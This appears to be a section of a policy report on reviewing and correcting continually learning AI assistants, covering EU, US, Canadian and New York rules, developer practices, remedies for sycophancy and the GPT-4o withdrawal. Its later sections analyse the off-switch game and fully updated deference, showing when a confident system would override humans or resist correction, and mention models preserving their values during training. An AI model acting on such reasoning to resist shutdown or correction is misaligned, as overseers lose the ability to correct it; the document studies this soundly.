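Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, warn that some researchers have come to treat ethics approval as a box to tick before they can start work. Stanford's panel had a similar problem early on, when researchers named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely, so it changed its form to require a specific plan for reducing each risk. Kim and colleagues observe that AI audits rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs rather than the organisation behind it.

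A company might prefer a review that looks responsible and changes nothing. Every researcher surveyed at Stanford said they would go through the review process again. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein says he had expected complaints about red tape and was pleasantly surprised. But people may also be happy to repeat a process that never stopped anyone. The 58% who said the process affected their design are better evidence that it did something, though they were judging their own work. There is little other evidence. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of ethics review at AI conferences did not examine whether the reviews shaped the research.

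Dawson and colleagues' remedy is to review research afterwards as well as approve it in advance. Each review of the assistant could begin by checking the previous review's predictions. If last year's reviewers predicted that a new memory feature would make people feel less lonely, this year's could check whether it did. A panel whose predictions kept failing would have to change its methods. This would do more than a longer form to stop reviewers from filling in forms without thought, because the data can prove them wrong.

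The workload is a harder problem. David Magnus, another of the Stanford panel's founders, named scaling as its biggest challenge when it had handled 35 or 40 proposals, and a company may make more than 40 changes to its product in two weeks. Reviewers will have to leave most changes to automated tests, so they need to know how good those tests are. To find out, the company could train a copy of the assistant to flatter people slightly more than usual and put it through the normal tests alongside the real one, without telling anyone which was which. If both passed, the reviewers would know that a year of clean results proved very little.

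## What laws and companies require today

Existing rules require much less than the review described above. None of the arrangements in the table below requires a company to use a comparison group to measure how a year of using its product affects people's lives. Among the laws, only the EU's Digital Services Act and Canada's directive explicitly require a review to consider wellbeing.

| Regime | What triggers a review | Who carries it out | What it examines | Power to force a change |
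|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Release, and later changes that were not planned | Mostly the provider itself | Health, safety, fundamental rights | Regulators can order corrections or withdrawal, and fine |
| EU Digital Services Act | Every year, and before risky new features | The platform, then an auditor it pays | Risks to society, including physical and mental wellbeing | The Commission can fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
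| US plans for changes to medical devices | Before sale, and for any change outside the plan | The FDA | Safety and effectiveness | The FDA can refuse permission or order a recall |
| Canada's directive | Before use, and when a system's functions or scope change | The department, with peer reviewers for higher-impact systems | Rights, health and wellbeing, economic interests, ecosystems | The Treasury Board can discipline departments |
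| New York City's bias audits | Within the year before an employer uses a tool | An independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and race | The city can fine, but no audit result obliges an employer to change a tool |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | Severe hazards | None outside the company |
| OpenAI's council on wellbeing | Regular meetings | Eight outside experts | Wellbeing | None, as it only advises |

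### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing, and safety parts of products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of most systems for sensitive uses assess the systems themselves. The main exception is biometric systems, some of which need an outside assessor.

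These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The legislators' reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. As of December 2026, therefore, nobody knows how well these duties work.

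The delay could last much longer for some systems. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This rule suits a product that stays the same, but it is unclear whether retraining a system on users' data for a year changes its design or only its behaviour. A company that thought retraining changed only behaviour could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and let it learn for years before the duties applied.

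The European Union AI Act's *Article 72* (2024) requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release by actively and systematically collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lives, to check that they still meet the Act's requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Monitoring duties have therefore formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so Article 72 applies to almost no systems yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, three months before the first postponed duties begin.

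Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor whether those systems still meet the Act's requirements, which do not include wellbeing as such. The provider of a hiring tool would have to look for falling accuracy or new bias, but would not have to find out whether people the tool rejected had given up looking for work.

Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the data a system later learns from. For example, a hiring tool might learn from the careers of the people it shortlisted. If it wrongly gives low scores to applicants from one part of a city, it never gets data on how they would have done, so updates don't correct the error. This provision is the closest in the Act to the case of Bob, whose AI system shaped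 the judgements it learned from. However, it concerns biased outputs, and a system can make its users easier to please without being biased against anyone.

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. These organisations must describe who will be affected, how the system could harm those people, and what the organisation will do if it does. They must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment if the facts change. The assessment is a forecast, and Article 27 does not require anyone to measure later whether it was right. Under the Omnibus, organisations can refer to an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and the AI Office,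 the Commission's AI regulator, is to design a simple questionnaire.

### Learning planned in advance

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Because a system that learns every day could otherwise need a new assessment every day, the article exempts changes to a learning system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must have assessed the changes beforehand.

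Suppose the provider of a hiring tool plans to retrain it every month on the same kind of data. The plan allows accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points from the original assessment and requires the tool to shortlist women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men. If retraining lowers that ratio from its original 0.90 to 0.85, the change is within the plan. If a later retraining lowers it from 0.85 to 0.78, the change is outside the plan, although the drop is only slightly larger. Because the limits are fixed at the original assessment, they catch slow drift that a comparison with last month's version would miss.

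A provider could also set the lower limit at 0.5, and then almost any drift would count as planned. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series it belongs to, but CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.) The main weakness of the exception is that providers draw this boundary themselves and, for most sensitive uses, also check whether their own systems have stayed inside it. A boundary wide enough to allow serious discrimination would break the Act's other requirements, but a regulator would have to detect the violation.

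CERRE gives the example of a retailer that bought a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification and so takes on the duties of a provider. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as using the tool for all vacancies, retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist. Lowering the score changes no code or training data, but it could affect who gets an interview more than retraining would. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial modifications.

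Even a well-planned update can cause harm elsewhere. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards, with alarms that go off more readily for those rated high-risk. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer data, as its plan allows, and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Some patients now get a lower rating, so the second system monitors them less closely. Nobody has changed the second system or tested it with the new ratings, and neither provider has made a substantial modification. Something similar could happen if thousands of firms had built tools on the imagined assistant and its makers then updated it.

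### Where a general assistant falls

The imagined assistant would not be high-risk in most of its uses. A firm that built a recruitment tool on it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that brings. CERRE considers the position much less clear when a personnel officer merely asks a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. The assistant also has no original conformity assessment against which to judge modifications. The Act's rules on continual learning therefore leave out the kind of system most people use.

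Some of the Act still applies, including a ban, in force since February 2025, on systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a system that learned to encourage vulnerable users to take drugs, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, if a regulator could show that the technique was purposeful. It is unlikely to cover an assistant that made people slightly lonelier.

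The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems whose provider makes the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can enter a company's premises, examine its records, order it to explain a system and keep data, and appoint outside auditors. It can order corrections and impose fines, as well as penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. These powers would be enough for a serious review of the assistant. But the Office can use them only to enforce duties in the Act, and the Act does not require a company to show that a general assistant is good for people.

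The Act could also make it harder to gather evidence. Companies often test an update by sending it to a random selection of users. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE found no equivalent for general-purpose models or other systems, so a company may be unsure whether a trial counts as research or as putting a product on the market. If regulators treated every trial as a release, companies would have a reason to run fewer trials.

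### The Digital Services Act and addictive design

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to requiring a periodic review of wellbeing. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for society, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must do this every year, and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take reasonable measures to reduce the risks and pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm. The firm must not have sold related services to the company in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. These duties cover an AI assistant only if it is part of such a service or counts as one itself.

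The DSA does not specify how to measure wellbeing, so a platform can describe a risk in general terms and list its safety features. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its design could harm users' physical and mental health, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. The company had screen-time tools and parental controls, but people could easily dismiss or overlook them. By the time of these findings, TikTok had gone through several annual assessments and two rounds of audits without making the changes the Commission wanted.

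The Commission objected to TikTok's basic design. It suggested switching off infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and changing the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The term "addictive design" has no precise legal definition. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, argues that it describes a whole service rather than a single feature. Endless scrolling removes the points at which people might stop, notifications bring them back, and the recommender system learns which posts each person finds rewarding. Users keep scrolling because they never know whether the next post will be good, much as people keep playing a slot machine. On this account, banning autoplay without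 changing the recommender system's objective would fix only part of the problem, because the system would still learn to hold people's attention by other means.

The Commission extended the same approach in two later findings. In July 2026, it issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram that could lead to fines of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). In November, it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender system over the feed's "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*), and the EU told the company to change the feed (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*). The Commission had also opened proceedings against the shopping site Shein in February, partly over points and other rewards for using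 the app.

All the findings against TikTok and Meta were preliminary, so the companies could still contest them or offer changes. The first fine under the DSA, which Computer Weekly puts at £104 million, went to X in December 2025, but it concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The process is slow. The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024 and took almost two years to reach the finding on addictive design and two years and nine months to reach the one on rabbit holes. A system retrained monthly would have gone through 33 versions in the longer period. A case can still succeed at that speed if the system's objective stays the same, and the Commission has begun to question that objective.

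### Medical devices

Since December 2022, American law has let medical device makers get approval for changes in advance. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the FDA, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and why the benefits outweigh the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The company can't approve its own plan, whereas most providers under the EU's exception can.

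The FDA first set out this idea in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In an example from the paper, a program in an intensive care unit reads patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when someone becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If a new version does this and passes the tests in the plan, the maker can release it. If the maker then finds that the program can also predict instability 15 minutes before it happens, this may be a better product, but the maker has to go back to the FDA because the plan did not cover prediction and doctors would use a forecast differently from an alarm.

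The example works because everyone agrees on what the device is for, and hospitals soon find out whether an alarm was false. A similar plan for the imagined assistant could allow the company to make answers about rashes more accurate, but require a new review before adding users' ratings to the reward. A test for whether the assistant was still good for people's friendships would be much harder to write.

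Approving a plan also matters less if nobody monitors the device afterwards. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. The review examined the public summaries of 692 devices, so some companies may monitor their devices without mentioning it there. Even so, a patient or hospital reading those summaries would usually find no sign of monitoring.

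Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. Clinicians typically notice a decline after it has done harm, and an average can hide a fall in accuracy for one group of patients. They propose formal tests instead. The first looks for a change in the data, for example because a hospital has begun treating older patients or because doctors have changed how they diagnose a disease. If there is one, a second test asks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount, τ. With *M*₀ as performance before release and *M*₁ as performance now, the monitor raises an alarm only if the data are strong enough to reject

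*M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ.

Suppose a hospital will tolerate a fall of three percentage points in a tool's accuracy, and the tool was right in 900 of 1,000 cases before release and 840 of 1,000 this year. The measured fall is six points, three more than allowed, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The excess is two standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. With only 200 cases in each period and the same percentages, the standard error would be about 3.4 points and the test would be inconclusive. Each case needs a confirmed diagnosis, which may take months or never arrive. Dolin and colleagues consider this shortage of confirmed answers one of the main unsolved problems.

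They also leave out language models, on the grounds that monitoring is unsolved even for tools that make simple predictions. For an assistant, the equivalent of a confirmed diagnosis would be knowing whether a conversation was good for someone.

### Public bodies and employers

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since April 2020. Before using a system to make or support a decision about someone, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. The level depends on how serious and reversible the system's effects could be on people's rights, health or wellbeing, and economic interests, and on ecosystems. Effects range from slight and brief at the lowest level to permanent at the highest. From the second level up, outside or independent experts must review the system. At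 the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

The assessment is public, and departments must also monitor results and update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change. These requirements are unusually complete, and they explicitly include wellbeing. However, officials answer the questionnaire about their own system and rely mostly on judgement, so they are estimating its effect on wellbeing before it has affected anyone.

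Many departments appear not to have completed assessments. In April 2024 the Canadian Press reported that researchers at Western University had counted 303 automated tools in use across Canada's federal government, when departments had published only 18 assessments. Many of the tools did not need an assessment because they did not make or support decisions about people, so the gap overstates the number of breaches. But an outsider could not easily tell which tools needed one. Departments answer to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, and citizens have no direct way to make them comply.

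Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

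For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these disclosures. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer whose tool produced poor results could decide that the law did not cover it, and a job applicant could not distinguish that employer from one with no tool. The researchers called this "null compliance" because the public cannot tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law.

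The city's enforcement did not fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants who don't know about a tool have no reason to complain about it.

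### What AI developers do

AI companies regularly review their most capable models, but mainly for catastrophic dangers. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report is meant to explain which dangers the company's models could create, what the company has done about them and how much risk remains. In some circumstances, outside experts review a version with few or no redactions. Reports this frequent suit learning systems better than an annual review would, and they cover models already in use. But they focus on severe hazards, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by an AI system, and nobody outside the company can make it act on the findings.

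The survey of frontier AI risks by Ziosi and colleagues helps explain this focus. It is based on safety standards whose main aim is to protect human life and physical integrity, and most of the AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems. Putting physical safety first is reasonable when a failure could kill people, but a model could pass every part of a review based on these standards while making millions of people slightly worse off.

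US law has so far followed the companies' approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It defines catastrophic risks as those where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The £2.6 billion loss in users' life satisfaction in the earlier example would not count, because it damages no property and is not an incident.

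OpenAI has done more on wellbeing. In October 2025 it set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight researchers and clinicians advise it on healthy AI use, especially for young people. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council can't block a release. Later that month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 15,000 people in a service with 10 million weekly users. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

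This is a real change, because six months earlier OpenAI had no release test even for sycophancy. However, the tests score only the model's replies, not what users do afterwards, and the 0.15% figure has no comparison group. Neither would detect loneliness that comes from asking an assistant for recipes.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, which could improve outsiders' access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a company could see training rewards and saved versions of its models. The pledges arose from concern about the pace of AI progress, so the evaluators will probably focus on severe hazards first. The pledges are voluntary and too recent to have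 produced results. Their value for wellbeing will depend on whether the evaluators can choose what to study and publish what they find.

### When users change the model

Continual learning could make many of these rules harder to apply. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, observes that lawmakers often treat a model as a finished product. Some laws, including SB 53 and parts of the EU's AI Act, use the amount of computing power spent on training to determine which models they cover. If a model gains abilities while people use it, that amount becomes a less reliable measure of what it can do. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later training, but only training that the developer applies.

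An audit before release has the same limitation. It could show that a model gives little help with dangerous biology, but a university laboratory might then spend a year using a version that keeps learning and accidentally teach it more. In the extreme case, each user would have a different model. Regulators would have to either limit how developers let their models change or examine individual copies, which would mean looking at what users had told their copies.

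Responsibility would also be harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurance. An insurance agent then uses it every day, and it gradually learns from her to discriminate. She caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model. Law usually works best when it puts responsibility on whoever can most easily prevent the harm, but in this example it isn't clear who that is, or whether anyone could.

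One answer is to hold developers responsible for deciding what a system may learn from its users, because they make that choice before anyone uses it. This resembles the advance plans in EU and US law. Wilf-Townsend stresses that such predictions are speculative, because no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that kept learning in this way when he wrote in December 2025.

### Whether binding review slows useful improvement

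Binding review delays improvements. If the hospital's new version rates elderly patients more accurately, every month of waiting leaves some of them with worse care. The company also has less reason to look for improvements if each one means months of paperwork. Small firms suffer most, because a review costs them a larger share of their income. EU legislators cited higher-than-expected compliance costs as a reason for the Omnibus. CERRE warns that too low a threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into legal providers of high-risk ones.

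Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how long harm would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a review holds up every update by one month. Of every 100 updates, 98 are good and each brings one unit of benefit a month, while two are harmful and each does five units of harm a month. The delay costs 98 units of benefit. If people would take a year to notice the harm, a review that caught both bad updates would prevent

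2 × 5 × 12 = 120 units of harm,

and would be worth having. If people would notice within two days, as they did with GPT‑4o's flattery, it would prevent less than one unit and would be a waste of time.

The calculation favours review for slow, hidden harm, but it assumes that reviewers can find in a month what users would take a year to notice. Because the effects have not happened yet, reviewers usually can't find them by measuring people's lives, but they can examine what the company plans to reward. For example, a reviewer would not have needed a year of data to ask how rewarding GPT‑4o based on users' ratings would affect its honesty.

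Existing rules support reviewing different changes in different ways. The FDA's change plans already let a company improve an alarm without waiting for a new review, as long as it stays within limits the FDA has approved. Under the EU's product rules, a company that makes a substantial change does not have to repeat tests on parts the change did not affect. Fixes for security faults or dangerous answers could go out at once and be reviewed afterwards. Only changes to a system's objective, the sources it learns from or its intended use would have to wait for review.

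Companies could still abuse a system of approved plans by describing a new objective as routine maintenance or by writing very broad plans. New York's experience suggests that they will use whatever discretion the law gives them, at least if nobody checks. Regulators therefore need some power to inspect what a company changed under its plan. The AI Office legally has that power, and from December 2027 it will be able to use it on high-risk systems that learn.

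## Changing a deployed system's goals after a review

Suppose reviewers conclude that the imagined assistant has become too agreeable, and the company accepts that it has to act. The company can give the assistant new instructions, change the reward used in future training, retrain the model, restore an earlier version, or withdraw the assistant.

| Remedy | How fast it works | What it changes | Main side effect |
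|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Within hours | Behaviour in every conversation, but not the weights | The fault may return when a conversation takes an unusual turn |
| Changed reward | Not until the next training run | What all later training favours | The new reward is another proxy, with gaps of its own |
| Retraining | Hours to months | The weights | Other behaviour can get worse, for example through refusals of harmless requests |
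| Earlier version | About a day | The weights | Later improvements disappear and older faults come back |
| Withdrawal | A day, or months with fair notice | Everything | Users also lose what was good about the system |

The remedies work best in combination. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI used new instructions to limit GPT‑4o's flattery while it rolled back the model. If a company restores earlier weights but keeps the reward that caused a problem, the next round of training will probably bring the problem back. Changing the reward addresses the cause, but it has no effect until the company retrains the model.

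A company can also change how its system behaves in only some conversations. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This doesn't affect conversations about everyday tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets, but it depends on software that recognises sensitive conversations, and it annoyed people who had deliberately picked a model.

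### Memory, customised versions and released weights

Stored memory can preserve a fault through any of these remedies. If the assistant's notes record that a user likes praise and dislikes questions, new instructions may not override the notes, and a model with new weights will still read them. Restoring an earlier version of the memory would remove the notes, but also the record of the user's allergy and everything else the assistant had learned since. Traces of a model can remain even after it is withdrawn. When GPT‑4o left ChatGPT, users could continue their existing chats with newer models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. A newer model that reads months of an older one's replies may pick up some of its manner.

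Customisation can interfere with corrections. A user who has told the assistant to be endlessly encouraging may unintentionally undo the company's new instructions. Businesses can also fine-tune their own versions of a model, and correcting the original doesn't change the weights of versions they have already made. When OpenAI withdraws a model, however, fine-tuned versions of it shut down on the same schedule, according to its developer documentation. A law firm that had spent months adapting a withdrawn model would lose that work, even if its version never had the fault.

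Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and none of the five remedies changes the copies other people hold. Changing the reward still helps future versions. The company can release a better version and explain why people should use it, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep running it.

### The off-switch game

These remedies also assume that the system will not interfere with them. In experiments, some models have acted to preserve their values during training. There is a general reason to expect this from a system that plans ahead, because being switched off or given a different objective would stop it from achieving its current one.

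*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it. The payoff is 0 if the robot is switched off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows which, and vetoes the action if it is bad. The expected values are

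acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
switching itself off: 0
proposing and waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does better by waiting, because the human's veto removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. It defers because her decision carries information about what she wants, so it needs no special rule about obedience. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

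The benefit of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. At a probability of 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the benefit falls from 4 to 0.2, and it reaches zero when the robot is completely certain.

Human error can turn the gain into a loss. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is then worth

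0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*,

which beats acting at once as long as *e* is below one third. For the robot that is 99% confident, the limit is about 2%. A confident robot would therefore override a person who was right 97 times out of 100.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

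σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*,

where *r* measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement strengthen the case for waiting, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad weakens it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

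Sometimes a robot should not defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to include a big red off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible about its goals. A robot with no idea what people want cannot tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

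Learning creates a difficulty because it reduces a system's uncertainty. After a year of ratings, the assistant might be 99% confident that users want reassurance. If reviewers then told it to reassure people less, and it reasoned like the robot, it would have 36 million ratings as evidence that the reviewers were wrong.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this weakness defeats the whole approach, an objection known as "fully updated deference". In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from how she uses the switch. A more capable system could avoid shutdown, learn as much as its methods allowed by watching people, and then act on what it had learned. If it could foresee this, it would have a reason to resist correction now.

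That would do no harm if the system ended up with an accurate picture of what people want. But suppose the assistant's learning method counts coming back to the app as proof that people got what they wanted. More observation would make it better at getting people to come back. The mistake is in the method, so more evidence gathered that way wouldn't correct it, and the system would calculate no benefit from letting anyone replace it.

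Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch paper, disagrees, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) sets out his replies. He argues that a system could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start, which they should never do. If its picture of people's values were only 0.1% wrong, people would probably still be far better off than they would be without its help. Russell also points out that continuing to watch is an action, which may use scarce resources or get in somebody's way. Unless watching is guaranteed to be harmless, the system has the usual reason to ask first.

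Yudkowsky answers that the system doesn't have to be certain before it stops asking. It will stop once it expects to lose more by collecting further evidence than it would gain, and will then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks that for any learning rule people now know how to write, this average would be far from what humans value. The disagreement is over whether a system could end up with a wrong picture of what people want that no evidence would correct.

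Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on that narrow question. A learning method can be wrong in ways that more data of the same kind never fix, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed for learning from comparisons. It is much less clear how bad the remaining error would be, or whether systems trained like today's would plan to protect it from correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives small examples in which a value-learning system with an incorrect reward function fails to accept correction, and concludes that such methods are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

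Several proposals try to make a system accept correction regardless of what it believes people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's suggestion that training could reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, which might make deference a stable trait. It also describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build agents with no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps uncertainty as a requirement but gives shutdown commands strict priority over every other task.

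Direct approaches suit periodic review better, because a review matters most when the system has confidently learned the wrong lesson. But unconditional obedience has drawbacks too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that designers should specify when a system should accept a shutdown request, since the desirable behaviour may depend on the circumstances. For example, an agent halfway through paying a company's staff might do less damage by finishing the payments before it shuts down.

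### The withdrawal of GPT‑4o

Users can also resist a correction. GPT‑4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT‑5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. Protests began within hours. OpenAI reversed the decision within a day, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

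OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it had restored the model because some paying customers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It had since given newer models more personality and added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. That figure probably understates demand among people who could choose the model, since OpenAI had restored it for paying users.

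The withdrawal of GPT‑4o was only partly a correction. OpenAI did not mention sycophancy in its announcement, and said it wanted to concentrate on models that more people use. But it had earlier described GPT‑5 as better than GPT‑4o at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

The protesters had different reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without warning. Others had given it a name and wrote as if grieving for a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes users who thought the new model reasoned worse.

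How OpenAI made the change also mattered. Of the 31 posts in Lai's study that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. The 52% figure is unreliable because it comes from so few posts. Lai did not find a similar link between such words and expressions of grief. OpenAI had also made the loss harder to accept by asking GPT‑4o to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT‑5.

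*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period of the campaign, using 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% called for continued access. A language model classified the posts, and checks on its reliability were unfinished. Both studies cover people who used the campaign's hashtag (381 accounts in Lai's and 6,270 in Wu's), so neither shows what most users thought.

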